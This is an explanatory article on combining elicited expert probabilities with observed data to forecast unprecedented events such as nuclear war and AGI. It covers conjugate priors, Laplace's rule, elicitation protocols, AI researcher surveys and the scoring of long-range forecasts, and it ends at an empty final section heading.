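# Combining expert probabilities with observed data to forecast distant, unprecedented events

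## What it means to treat an expert's probability as data

To forecast an event with few or no past instances, an analyst can ask experts how likely it is, write their answers down as a probability distribution, and then revise that distribution according to what has and has not happened so far. The structured questioning is called elicitation. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) trace its literature back to the 1960s and include both the interview and any computation that turns the answers into a distribution. Reliability engineers use the method for machine parts that seldom fail. Forecasters have also applied it to much larger events that may be decades away and have no record of past failures.

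Two such events, nuclear war and artificial general intelligence (AGI), will serve as running examples. Nuclear war here means an exchange of nuclear weapons between two states that both have them. Such a war became possible when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it had not happened in the 77 years to October 2026. AGI means, for now, a machine that can do practically any intellectual work a person can do. Published forecasts define AGI in various ways, and their dates depend heavily on the definition. By the demanding definition used here, AGI has not arrived.

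The simplest estimate of how often something happens is the number of times it has happened divided by the time spent watching. For both examples, that is zero. As a forecast, zero would mean that nuclear war can never happen, which no one planning for it believes. Bayesian updating also couldn't correct the estimate, because it multiplies probabilities, and zero times anything is zero. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths.

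Observed frequencies alone can set an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet occurred. If the true rate were above about 3/n a year, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more events in n years, so 77 years without an event are evidence against any rate above roughly 3.9% a year. But a forecaster needs an estimate as well as an upper limit. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, addressed the same problem in physics and health physics, where a counter may register nothing during a measurement. He found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian statistics, where he had to compare several prior distributions.

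### Updating an unknown yearly rate

A Bayesian analysis starts from the admission that nobody knows the yearly rate, and it spreads probability over the possible values. That spread is the prior. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the spread after taking the data into account:

p(rate | data) = p(data | rate) × p(rate) / p(data)

The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the chance of seeing exactly these data if the rate had that value. The denominator only makes the results add up to 1.

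Suppose an expert thinks the yearly chance of nuclear war is either 2% or 0.2%, and finds the two equally believable. Her average estimate is 1.1%. The chance of 50 years in a row without nuclear war is 36% if the higher figure is right (0.98^50) and 90% if the lower one is. After seeing 50 such years, she should give the higher figure a 29% probability and the lower one 71%, which reduces her average estimate to 0.72%.

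Real priors usually cover a continuum of rates, which can make the arithmetic laborious, but in two cases it reduces to counting. The first treats every year as a trial that either contains the event or does not, with an unknown chance p. A beta distribution with parameters a and b gives each value of p a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). If s of n observed years contain the event, the likelihood is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^(n−s). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + n − s. The prior parameters therefore act as pseudo-observations, as if someone had already observed a years with the event and b years without it before the record began. The prior mean of p is a/(a + b), and n years without the event lower it to a/(a + b + n).

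The second case drops the division into trials and lets events fall at any moment. In a Poisson process they arrive independently of one another at a constant rate of λ a year, and the chance of k events in n years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). The matching prior is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ). Joyce (2014), in *A short introduction to Bayesian statistics, part III*, derives the update in a few lines. The product is another gamma distribution, with these parameters:

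- α becomes α + k
- β becomes β + n

A gamma prior amounts to α virtual events in β virtual years, with a mean rate of α/β. Observing k real events in n real years changes the mean to (α + k)/(β + n). If no events occur, α stays the same and β increases by n.

A prior of 1 virtual event in 100 virtual years has a mean rate of 1% a year. After 50 years without an event, it becomes 1 event in 150 years, or 0.67% a year. *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate*, a tutorial on CRAN, the public archive of packages for the R programming language, expresses the same result as a weighted average, with weight β/(β + n) on the prior mean and n/(β + n) on the mean of the data. Here β is the 100 virtual years and n is the 50 observed years, so the weights are two thirds and one third. Since the data have a mean of zero, the weighted average is two thirds of 1%.

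Priors with the same mean can hold very different amounts of conviction. Ten virtual events in 1,000 virtual years also average 1% a year, yet 50 quiet years bring that prior down only to 0.95%. A tenth of a virtual event in 10 virtual years falls all the way to 0.17%. The difference lies in the prior weight, the amount of real data it would take to match the prior's influence, and for a rate of events the natural measure of it is α. The standard deviation of the rate, divided by its mean, equals 1/√α. So at α = 1 the uncertainty is as large as the estimate itself, and at α = 100 it is a tenth as large. Joyce's own illustration is a prior with a mean of 2 events per time unit, which he equates with 100 observations in 50 time units. (That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2. His text has 0.25, for which his formulas give 64 observations in 32 units.)

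For an event that has never happened, k is zero, so the numerator is just the prior's α, and the observed record can only increase the denominator. Joyce also considers a "know-nothing" prior, no events in no time, under which the estimate is the observed frequency, which is zero for nuclear war. Any forecast above zero therefore depends heavily on where α comes from.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the best-known choice. His rule of succession gives the probability of a success on the next trial, after S successes in T trials, as (S + 1)/(T + 2), where a success means that the event occurs. The rule follows from a uniform prior (the beta distribution with a = b = 1), under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that people often interpret this as adding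 one virtual success and one virtual failure to the real counts, which keeps the estimate above zero. For nuclear war, with S = 0 and T = 77 years, the rule gives 1/79, or about 1.3% for the coming year. Sevilla and Erdil cite a forecast in which Samotsvety, a forecasting group, applied the rule to a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO.

The answer depends on what counts as a trial, and often there is no clear basis for choosing. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake, and two seismologists who want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. Her colleague uses ten yearly trials and multiplies the successive chances, 11/12 × 12/13 and so on up to 20/21, to get 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because the same data updated different priors. Before any observation, the first gave a quiet decade even odds,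 while the second, by assuming ignorance about each year, implicitly gave it only a 1 in 11 chance.

Sevilla and Erdil's remedy amounts to using the gamma form with one virtual event and no virtual years. After T quiet years, the chance of no event in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T), whatever the unit of time. They reach the same formula by making the trials in Laplace's rule ever shorter. It gives a 1.3% chance of nuclear war in the next year, much as before, and a 50% chance in the next 77 years. The second figure has little to do with nuclear war, because the formula gives anything that has not happened in T years an even chance of happening in the next T years.

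That is a lot to infer from a record with no events in it, and Sevilla and Erdil attribute it to the virtual success, which makes low rates artificially unlikely. The rule therefore gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. They think a prior that uses background information is better when such information is available, as in Tom Davidson's work on AGI. Laplace made the same point with the sunrise. From some 5,000 years of mornings he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise again, but he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood why it rises.

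### What the counting assumes

Adding quiet years to β makes sense only if those years are informative about future ones. The Italian statistician and actuary Bruno de Finetti expressed this condition as a forecaster's judgement that the trials, here years, are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If one year in ten had a war, for example, the forecaster would consider it equally likely to have been the third year or the eighth. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an unlimited series of yes-or-no trials to be exchangeable must reason as if each trial had the same unknown chance, with a prior over what that chance is. The unknown yearly rate therefore follows from the decision to treat the years as exchangeable, and need not be a physical property of the world like the half-life of an isotope.

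That decision is easier to make for nuclear war than for AGI. The year 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba, looks more dangerous than 1995, but a forecaster who cannot tell which of them the coming decades will resemble may accept treating the two years alike. In the 1950s, only a few people worked on artificial intelligence, using computers weaker than a modern wristwatch. It is hard to argue that their failure to build AGI in 1957 is as informative as a failure in 2025, when the effort was far larger.

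A forecaster also has to decide which cases to count. The set of past cases she considers similar to the event is its reference class. Nuclear war might belong with the years since 1949, with crises between nuclear powers, or with wars between great powers over several centuries, and each choice changes n and perhaps k. If she defined nuclear war as any wartime use of a nuclear weapon, Hiroshima and Nagasaki would count, and the record would no longer be free of events. AGI might belong with years of AI research or with other ambitious technologies that people have tried to build. The formulas work with any of these counts, so they can't help her choose among them.

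An event such as AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so "hazard" is a better term than "rate". The hazard is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. In the gamma model the true hazard is constant, but the forecaster's estimate of it, α/(β + n), falls with each year that passes without the event, because each such year is evidence of a lower hazard. If the true hazard is in fact rising, as it plausibly would be for AGI while research effort grows, a forecaster who uses the constant-hazard formula will lower her estimate while the hazard increases.

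### Two readings of a virtual event

On one reading, a virtual event summarizes similar cases that the expert has seen. In *Elicitation of Weibull priors*, Bousquet (2010) builds on an idea he credits to Lindley, that a perfect expert opinion would resemble a real survey and supply a sample of m independent lifetimes. He applies it to a device in the secondary water circuit of French nuclear plants. A plant operator and a component vendor both put the device's median lifetime at 250 months. The operator's 90% range is 200 to 300 months, while the vendor, who had a wider variety of operating conditions in mind, gives 100 to 500. Both experts were plausibly drawing on devices whose working lives they knew something about.

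The other reading treats virtual data as a measure of strength of belief, with no claim that the cases ever existed. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (2020) defines a prior's effective sample size in a similar way, as the approximate number of observations that would carry the same information. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior* (2014) explains the calculation in more detail. A conjugate prior, such as the beta or gamma, keeps its form under updating. It equals the posterior from adding M hypothetical observations to a baseline "non-informative" prior. When combined with N real observations, it contributes M/(N + M) of the information. In the worked example above, with years as the unit, that share is 100/150, or two thirds.

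The baseline matters because it affects how many virtual trials a prior contains. Laplace's uniform prior contains two if the baseline is a beta distribution with both parameters at zero, and none if the baseline is the uniform prior itself. A count of observed cases would not depend on this convention.

Bousquet uses both readings. He wants m to look like a sample size because safety authorities ask how much of a result rests on opinion and how much on data, and they can understand a ratio of virtual to real observations. He also recommends that the analyst and the expert discuss m. Yet he allows values of 1 or less for vague or doubtful experts, and suggests such values may suit a group whose members have probably influenced one another. A value below 1 can only be a grade for reliability, because no one can observe a fraction of a failure.

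For machine parts, the two readings can be checked against each other. If an expert's stated range implies 40 virtual failures and she has seen six, the analyst can ask her why the numbers differ. No such comparison is possible for nuclear war or AGI, because no expert has seen a case. "One virtual event in 100 virtual years" can summarise experience only if the analyst includes analogues, such as other wars or technologies, and names them. Otherwise it describes how firmly the expert holds her view and how fast years without an event should lower her estimate. Critics dispute that any such number is warranted for these events, but an expert who offers one can at least check what it implies. Her estimate starts at 1% a year and should fall to 0.67% after 50 more years without an event. If she says it would hardly move, α = 1 (one virtual event) is too low for her, even if she did mean 1%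 a year.

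## Asking experts for long-horizon probabilities

An expert can check what her probability implies only after she has given one, and the wording of the question can change her answer severalfold. Mikkola and colleagues divide the work between an expert, who knows the subject, and an analyst, who runs the conversation and turns her answers into a distribution, sometimes with the help of software. Few statistical modelers do any of this formally. Mikkola and colleagues attribute this to methods that fit only particular models, software that doesn't connect with the usual tools, and a shortage of success stories, though they acknowledge that this diagnosis rests partly on their own experience.

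### Writing the question

The analyst first defines the event precisely enough that people who disagree about its likelihood would still agree on whether it had happened. "An exchange of nuclear weapons between two states" leaves unclear whether to count a warhead launched by mistake and shot down, or one that explodes at sea and draws a single shot in reply. If two experts treat those cases differently, they are giving probabilities for different events, and the average of their answers is not a valid estimate for either event.

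AI catastrophes are harder to define. According to IDM's news report *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a study published in June 2026 by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Officials could count the deaths and estimate the losses, but people would argue, possibly for years, about whether democracy had suffered damage on that scale.

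Then the analyst chooses the experts. For nuclear war, he needs people who know the ways one could start: historians of past crises, officers who have handled the weapons, and engineers who understand how warning systems fail. For AI, the obvious candidates are the people who build it, but researchers who chose a field may be unusually optimistic about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this selection effect among the limitations of expert surveys.

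The questions should be about things an expert could in principle observe. Mikkola and colleagues point out that a star's weight means something to an astronomer whatever statistical model she uses, while many parameters have no meaning outside their model. The α and β of a gamma prior are examples, and few historians could say whether α should be 1 or 3. But they can say how likely they think a nuclear war is by 2050, and the analyst can work out the parameters from a few such answers.

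A forecaster needs each expert's probabilities for several dates, because a probability for a single date gives little information about timing. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If she believes the hazard is constant, she should also give it a 29% chance within 10 years and 75% within 40. If she instead gives 10% for 10 years and 90% for 40, she expects the hazard to rise.

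The analyst can use the same three answers to give the expert feedback, by calculating a probability that they imply. She gave 10% to AGI arriving in the first decade and another 40% to the second, so if the first decade passes without AGI, her probability for the second should be 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. She may find that reasonable, or she may realise that she never meant to be so confident about the 2040s and change her numbers. The analyst should also ask for her reasons, which can reveal assumptions, such as that no war or regulation will interrupt the research.

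### Four protocols

Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical model are established protocols for taking a group through these steps. They differ in their later stages, but in all four the experts first answer alone, so that the most senior person doesn't set the range for everyone else.

| Protocol | After the first private answers | Final result | Needs test questions with known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
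| Delphi | Experts read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, then revise, often more than once | Usually the median and spread of the last round | No |
| SHELF | Experts discuss their differences in a meeting | One distribution that the group accepts | No |
| IDEA | Experts discuss the anonymised answers, then answer privately again | Average of the second answers | Only for optional weighting |
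| Cooke's classical model | The analyst scores each expert on test questions | Average weighted by score | Yes |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed Delphi in the 1950s. The MIT study used it in late 2025, when 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM reports that seeing other people's reasons didn't produce a consensus on priorities. When the experts named their top three concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. When a panel does converge, readers can't tell from the final numbers whether its members learned something from the reasons or simply moved towards the majority.

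SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, uses discussion to bring experts to a shared probability distribution. The analyst circulates a written summary of the evidence and gives the experts some practice. At the meeting, each expert privately writes down a plausible range for the unknown quantity, then a median, then the quartiles, which divide the possibilities on each side of the median into equally likely halves. The analyst fits a curve to each person's numbers and shows the curves together, and the experts explain why they differ. The analyst then asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so that people who still disagree can settle on one distribution. The analyst tells them what that distribution implies until they accept it. Much depends on whether the analyst can stop one confident person from deciding what the observer would believe.

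IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert looks into the question and gives her lowest plausible probability, her highest, and only then her best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate tend to set their ranges too narrowly around it. The experts then discuss the question to share evidence and find out whether anyone has read it differently. Afterwards everyone answers privately again, and the analyst averages these second answers. An expert whose answer is still far from the others doesn't have to change it, and it still counts in the average.

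Roger Cooke, a mathematician, wanted experts to earn their influence. In his classical model, the questionnaire includes test questions, typically ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values mark out four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. With N test questions, Cooke measures the discrepancy as

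2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the expected share for each interval and sᵢ the actual share. Her calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a discrepancy at least this large through bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert gives a range and a median for each of ten questions. One true answer falls below her range, one falls above it, and the other eight fall inside, four below her medians and four above. Her calibration score is 0.83. A colleague gives narrower ranges, and half the answers fall outside them, three below and two above. Of the other five, two fall below her medians and three above. Her calibration score is 0.014. Cooke multiplies calibration by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a threshold.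 Even if the colleague passed the threshold and had three times the first expert's information score, she would have only about a twentieth of the first expert's weight.

### When no similar question will resolve soon

Of these protocols, only Cooke's requires testing experts against known outcomes, and such tests are less reliable guides when the event being forecast is distant. A good test question requires the same knowledge as the real one. For valve failure rates, the analyst can test an engineer on valves from plants she has never visited. For AGI in 2050, he can ask only about the past or the next few years, and an expert who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no particular skill at forecasting decades ahead. Cooke's formula would still give that expert most of the weight. For nuclear war, the analyst might ask about missile tests or border clashes, but these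 happen often, and skill at estimating their frequency is weak evidence of good judgement about something that has never happened.

IDEA loses only its optional weighting, so the analyst can use a plain average instead. Delphi and SHELF lose no steps, but neither has a step that could catch a mistake the whole panel shares.

Long horizons also weaken incentives and feedback. Organisers often reward forecasters for accuracy, but a payment due in 2050 is a weak incentive. Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, and someone who makes 25-year forecasts will see the outcome of only one or two in a career.

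### The AI Impacts surveys

Large surveys usually omit discussion and feedback so they can include many more respondents. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four surveys and answers questions about the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey, in which 352 researchers took part.

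*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues. The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question concerned feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. Respondents were to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates leave out the chance that something like a nuclear war stops the research.

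Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves year by year. The gamma distribution here describes when the milestone arrives, not an unknown yearly rate as in the earlier examples. The mean curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The others were given fixed periods and supplied the probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away for those who supplied years and 34 for those who supplied probabilities. The raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also differ, so the curve fitting didn't create this gap. The median respondent who supplied years put a 50% chance at 20 years, but the median respondent who supplied probabilities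 gave only 30% for the same period. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in their preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that they don't know which version is more accurate. They weighted the two equally to get the combined forecast of 24 years.

A second question produced a larger gap. It asked 774 of the respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence, although the two ought to arrive at about the same time because occupations consist largely of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

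Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations but cannot choose among them. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do, which may have reminded them of obstacles. They may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but overlooked it when they read "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Also, only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

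A change of wording that should hardly matter alters the yearly rate in a prior by a factor of four. If the hazard is constant, a 50% chance within 24 years corresponds to about 3% a year, and a 50% chance within 93 years to about 0.7%.

Estimates of small probabilities may depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when respondents had seen example odds for other unlikely events. Researchers with quantitative training may be less affected by this, but an analyst who asks about the yearly chance of nuclear war, which could easily be a fraction of a percent, would still be wise to ask in more than one format.

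About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the survey's risk estimates would be too high. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but respondents could still hold different opinions from non-respondents in the same group.

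AI Impacts collected the next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The 50% date was now 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for all occupations. The organisers think the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues used to find participants. The answers were also 21 months old when published, which is a long time in this field.

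In the simple counting model, a year without the event pushes the 50% date further away. The researchers' date instead moved five years earlier, from 2047 to 2042, in little more than a year, presumably because they had seen progress that isn't captured by counting years without AGI.

### From thousands of answers to one curve

Adamczewski's main technical complaint is about the gamma curves. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can pass through two of a respondent's three points but generally not all three. The fitting procedure also minimised the squared error in the probabilities, so a miss of five percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%. One respondent put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, but on the fitted curve it was 99.98%, or about 5,000 to 1.

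Adamczewski recommends a loss function that penalises such errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, or a flexible curve that matches all three answers exactly. With thousands of respondents, the correction makes very little difference to the overall result. It matters more when an analyst turns each of five experts' answers into a prior, because one bad fit can then carry a fifth of the weight. The respondents typed their numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves, so they had no chance to object to them.

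The choice of how to average the curves matters more, and Adamczewski is unsure about it. Averaging the years works badly because a few people entered enormous numbers. For a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Averaging the probabilities for each year avoids this but can hide a split among respondents. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the fitted probabilities cluster near zero and near 100%, so the mean falls between the clusters and matches almost no respondent's view.

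His own summary takes medians and merges the questions about tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For tasks alone, the original method gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. He is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that taking medians is. Merging prevents people from quoting only the earlier date, which he found was more widely reported. But 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that conflict for unknown reasons, not a better measurement of what the researchers believe.

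He is more confident that a summary should show the disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. An analyst who uses only the 20% loses this information, and the resulting prior may look much more certain than the opinions behind it.

### Asking what the panel will believe later

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Each month until 2028, it surveys the same group of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 60 "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists also explain their answers, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds.

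Many of the questions have measurable answers by 2030, such as the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. The institute can then see who forecast well and look up what the same people expected for 2040. This partly replaces Cooke's test questions, if skill at five-year forecasts carries over to fifteen-year ones. Identifying the better forecasters matters because the panelists disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

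Measurement cannot resolve some questions, such as whether LEAP's slow, moderate or rapid scenario best describes AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute therefore asked each panelist to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The panel's vote can then settle the question, and the institute can reward accurate predictions.

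On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The institute published these results in November 2025 as probabilities, reporting a "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030. Critics objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

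Two panelists could both answer 23% and still disagree about how likely a majority is to choose the rapid scenario. One is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that about a quarter of her colleagues will call it rapid, so she sees no chance of a majority. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will call it rapid, and otherwise expects no votes for that scenario, which puts the chance of a majority at 23%. By early December the institute had corrected both its report and its announcement, which now give the figure as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

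An analyst using the original wording might have entered a hazard of about 5% a year for transformative AI, a number the experts never gave. Critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected even less progress could still choose it as the best match. That is a fair reading of the question, but it means a vote for "slow" covers everything from stagnation to considerable progress.

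### Language models as experts

Language models can answer the same questionnaires in minutes and at little cost. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and averaged five runs of each. The 1,321 researchers who answered that question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. In the December 2024 survey, as Portfolio reports, the researchers' median was 10%, the same as the models' figure.

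Kauk cautions that the models' answers are not independent judgements. They probably reflect the training data, including published expert polls, and developers' choices in aligning the models. Pooling the survey with the 241 models could therefore count many of the same researchers twice, and agreement among the models would add very little evidence. The comparison shows how closely the models' answers match human ones, but not how accurate they are. To measure accuracy, he would need questions whose answers became known only after a model's training had ended, and none exist yet for events decades away.

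## How accurate long-range expert forecasts have been

An analyst who treats an expert's answer as virtual data should decide how much data it counts as based on how accurate such experts have been. Cooke's weights are meant to measure this accuracy with test questions. Better evidence would come from forecasts made decades in advance whose target dates have now passed. Few exist, because researchers seldom asked for numbers they would have to wait 25 years to score.

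### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some long-range forecasts as a sideline to a large study of political experts. The study's main questions covered the next one to five years. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

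Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, including Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a verifiable test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them correctly.

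Fifteen of the forecasters had worked professionally on nuclear weapons or proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The study compares each set of specialists with the remaining forecasters, who were highly educated generalists. Its main measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

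The table includes two mechanical benchmarks. "No change" gives every event a probability of zero. "Base rate" gives every case a probability equal to how often such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Average Brier score | Proliferation, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
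| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On nuclear proliferation, specialists only matched the benchmarks at five years, but at 25 years their error was half that of the base rate. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and at 25 years neither group was much more accurate than the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that nuclear bomb engineering follows well-understood principles, while political science has fewer principles for predicting when borders will move.

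The proliferation result is less solid than it seems. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea counted as proliferating. India and Pakistan tested in the same month of 1998, and North Korea tested in 2006. The statistical comparison uses 126 combinations of country and period, so it counts those three decisions several times. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to write zero, and 65% of all answers were zero.

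The result is also hard to apply to nuclear war or AGI, because the specialists' advantage came almost entirely from telling risky countries from safe ones. The two groups were nearly equal in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. An expert forecasting a single event has no set of cases to compare and must get the overall level of risk right, which specialist knowledge did little to improve.

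The forecasters' average probabilities were at least roughly right for both subjects. Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation cases came true, and the average forecast was 6 percentage points too high. For borders, 23% came true, and the average was 3 points too low. Forecasts for different horizons were less consistent with each other. If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance within five years implies 19% within ten and 41% within 25. The proliferation specialists came closest to this pattern, but most forecasters who gave 10% or more for five years gave lower long-range probabilities than a constant hazard implies. An analyst would therefore infer a higher yearly rate from their five-year answers than from their 25-year answers.

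### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test covers a much shorter period. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some extending to 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people who forecast the next few years well also hold distinctive views about the distant future. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had proposed tournaments of this kind, combining strict scoring of short-term forecasts with debate on long-term ones.

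By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them in September of that year. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The institute's own summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

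| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four errors may have one cause, since anyone who underestimated the general progress of language models would have made all of them. Forecasters underestimated that progress on another occasion too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which experts and superforecasters gave very little probability to the scores that models reached on the MATH benchmark.

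On climate technology, the same tournament's forecasters were too optimistic rather than too cautious. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Any statistical correction for expert bias would have to be specific to the subject, because one that made AI forecasts more optimistic would have made these climate forecasts worse.

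Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, however, they did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that kept moving as before. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this beat assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

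The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An analyst therefore cannot use these scores to choose between a forecaster who thinks disaster is likely and one who thinks it is remote. A link may still exist, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill only roughly, and that noise pushes any correlation towards zero. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

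### Recent forecasts about AI

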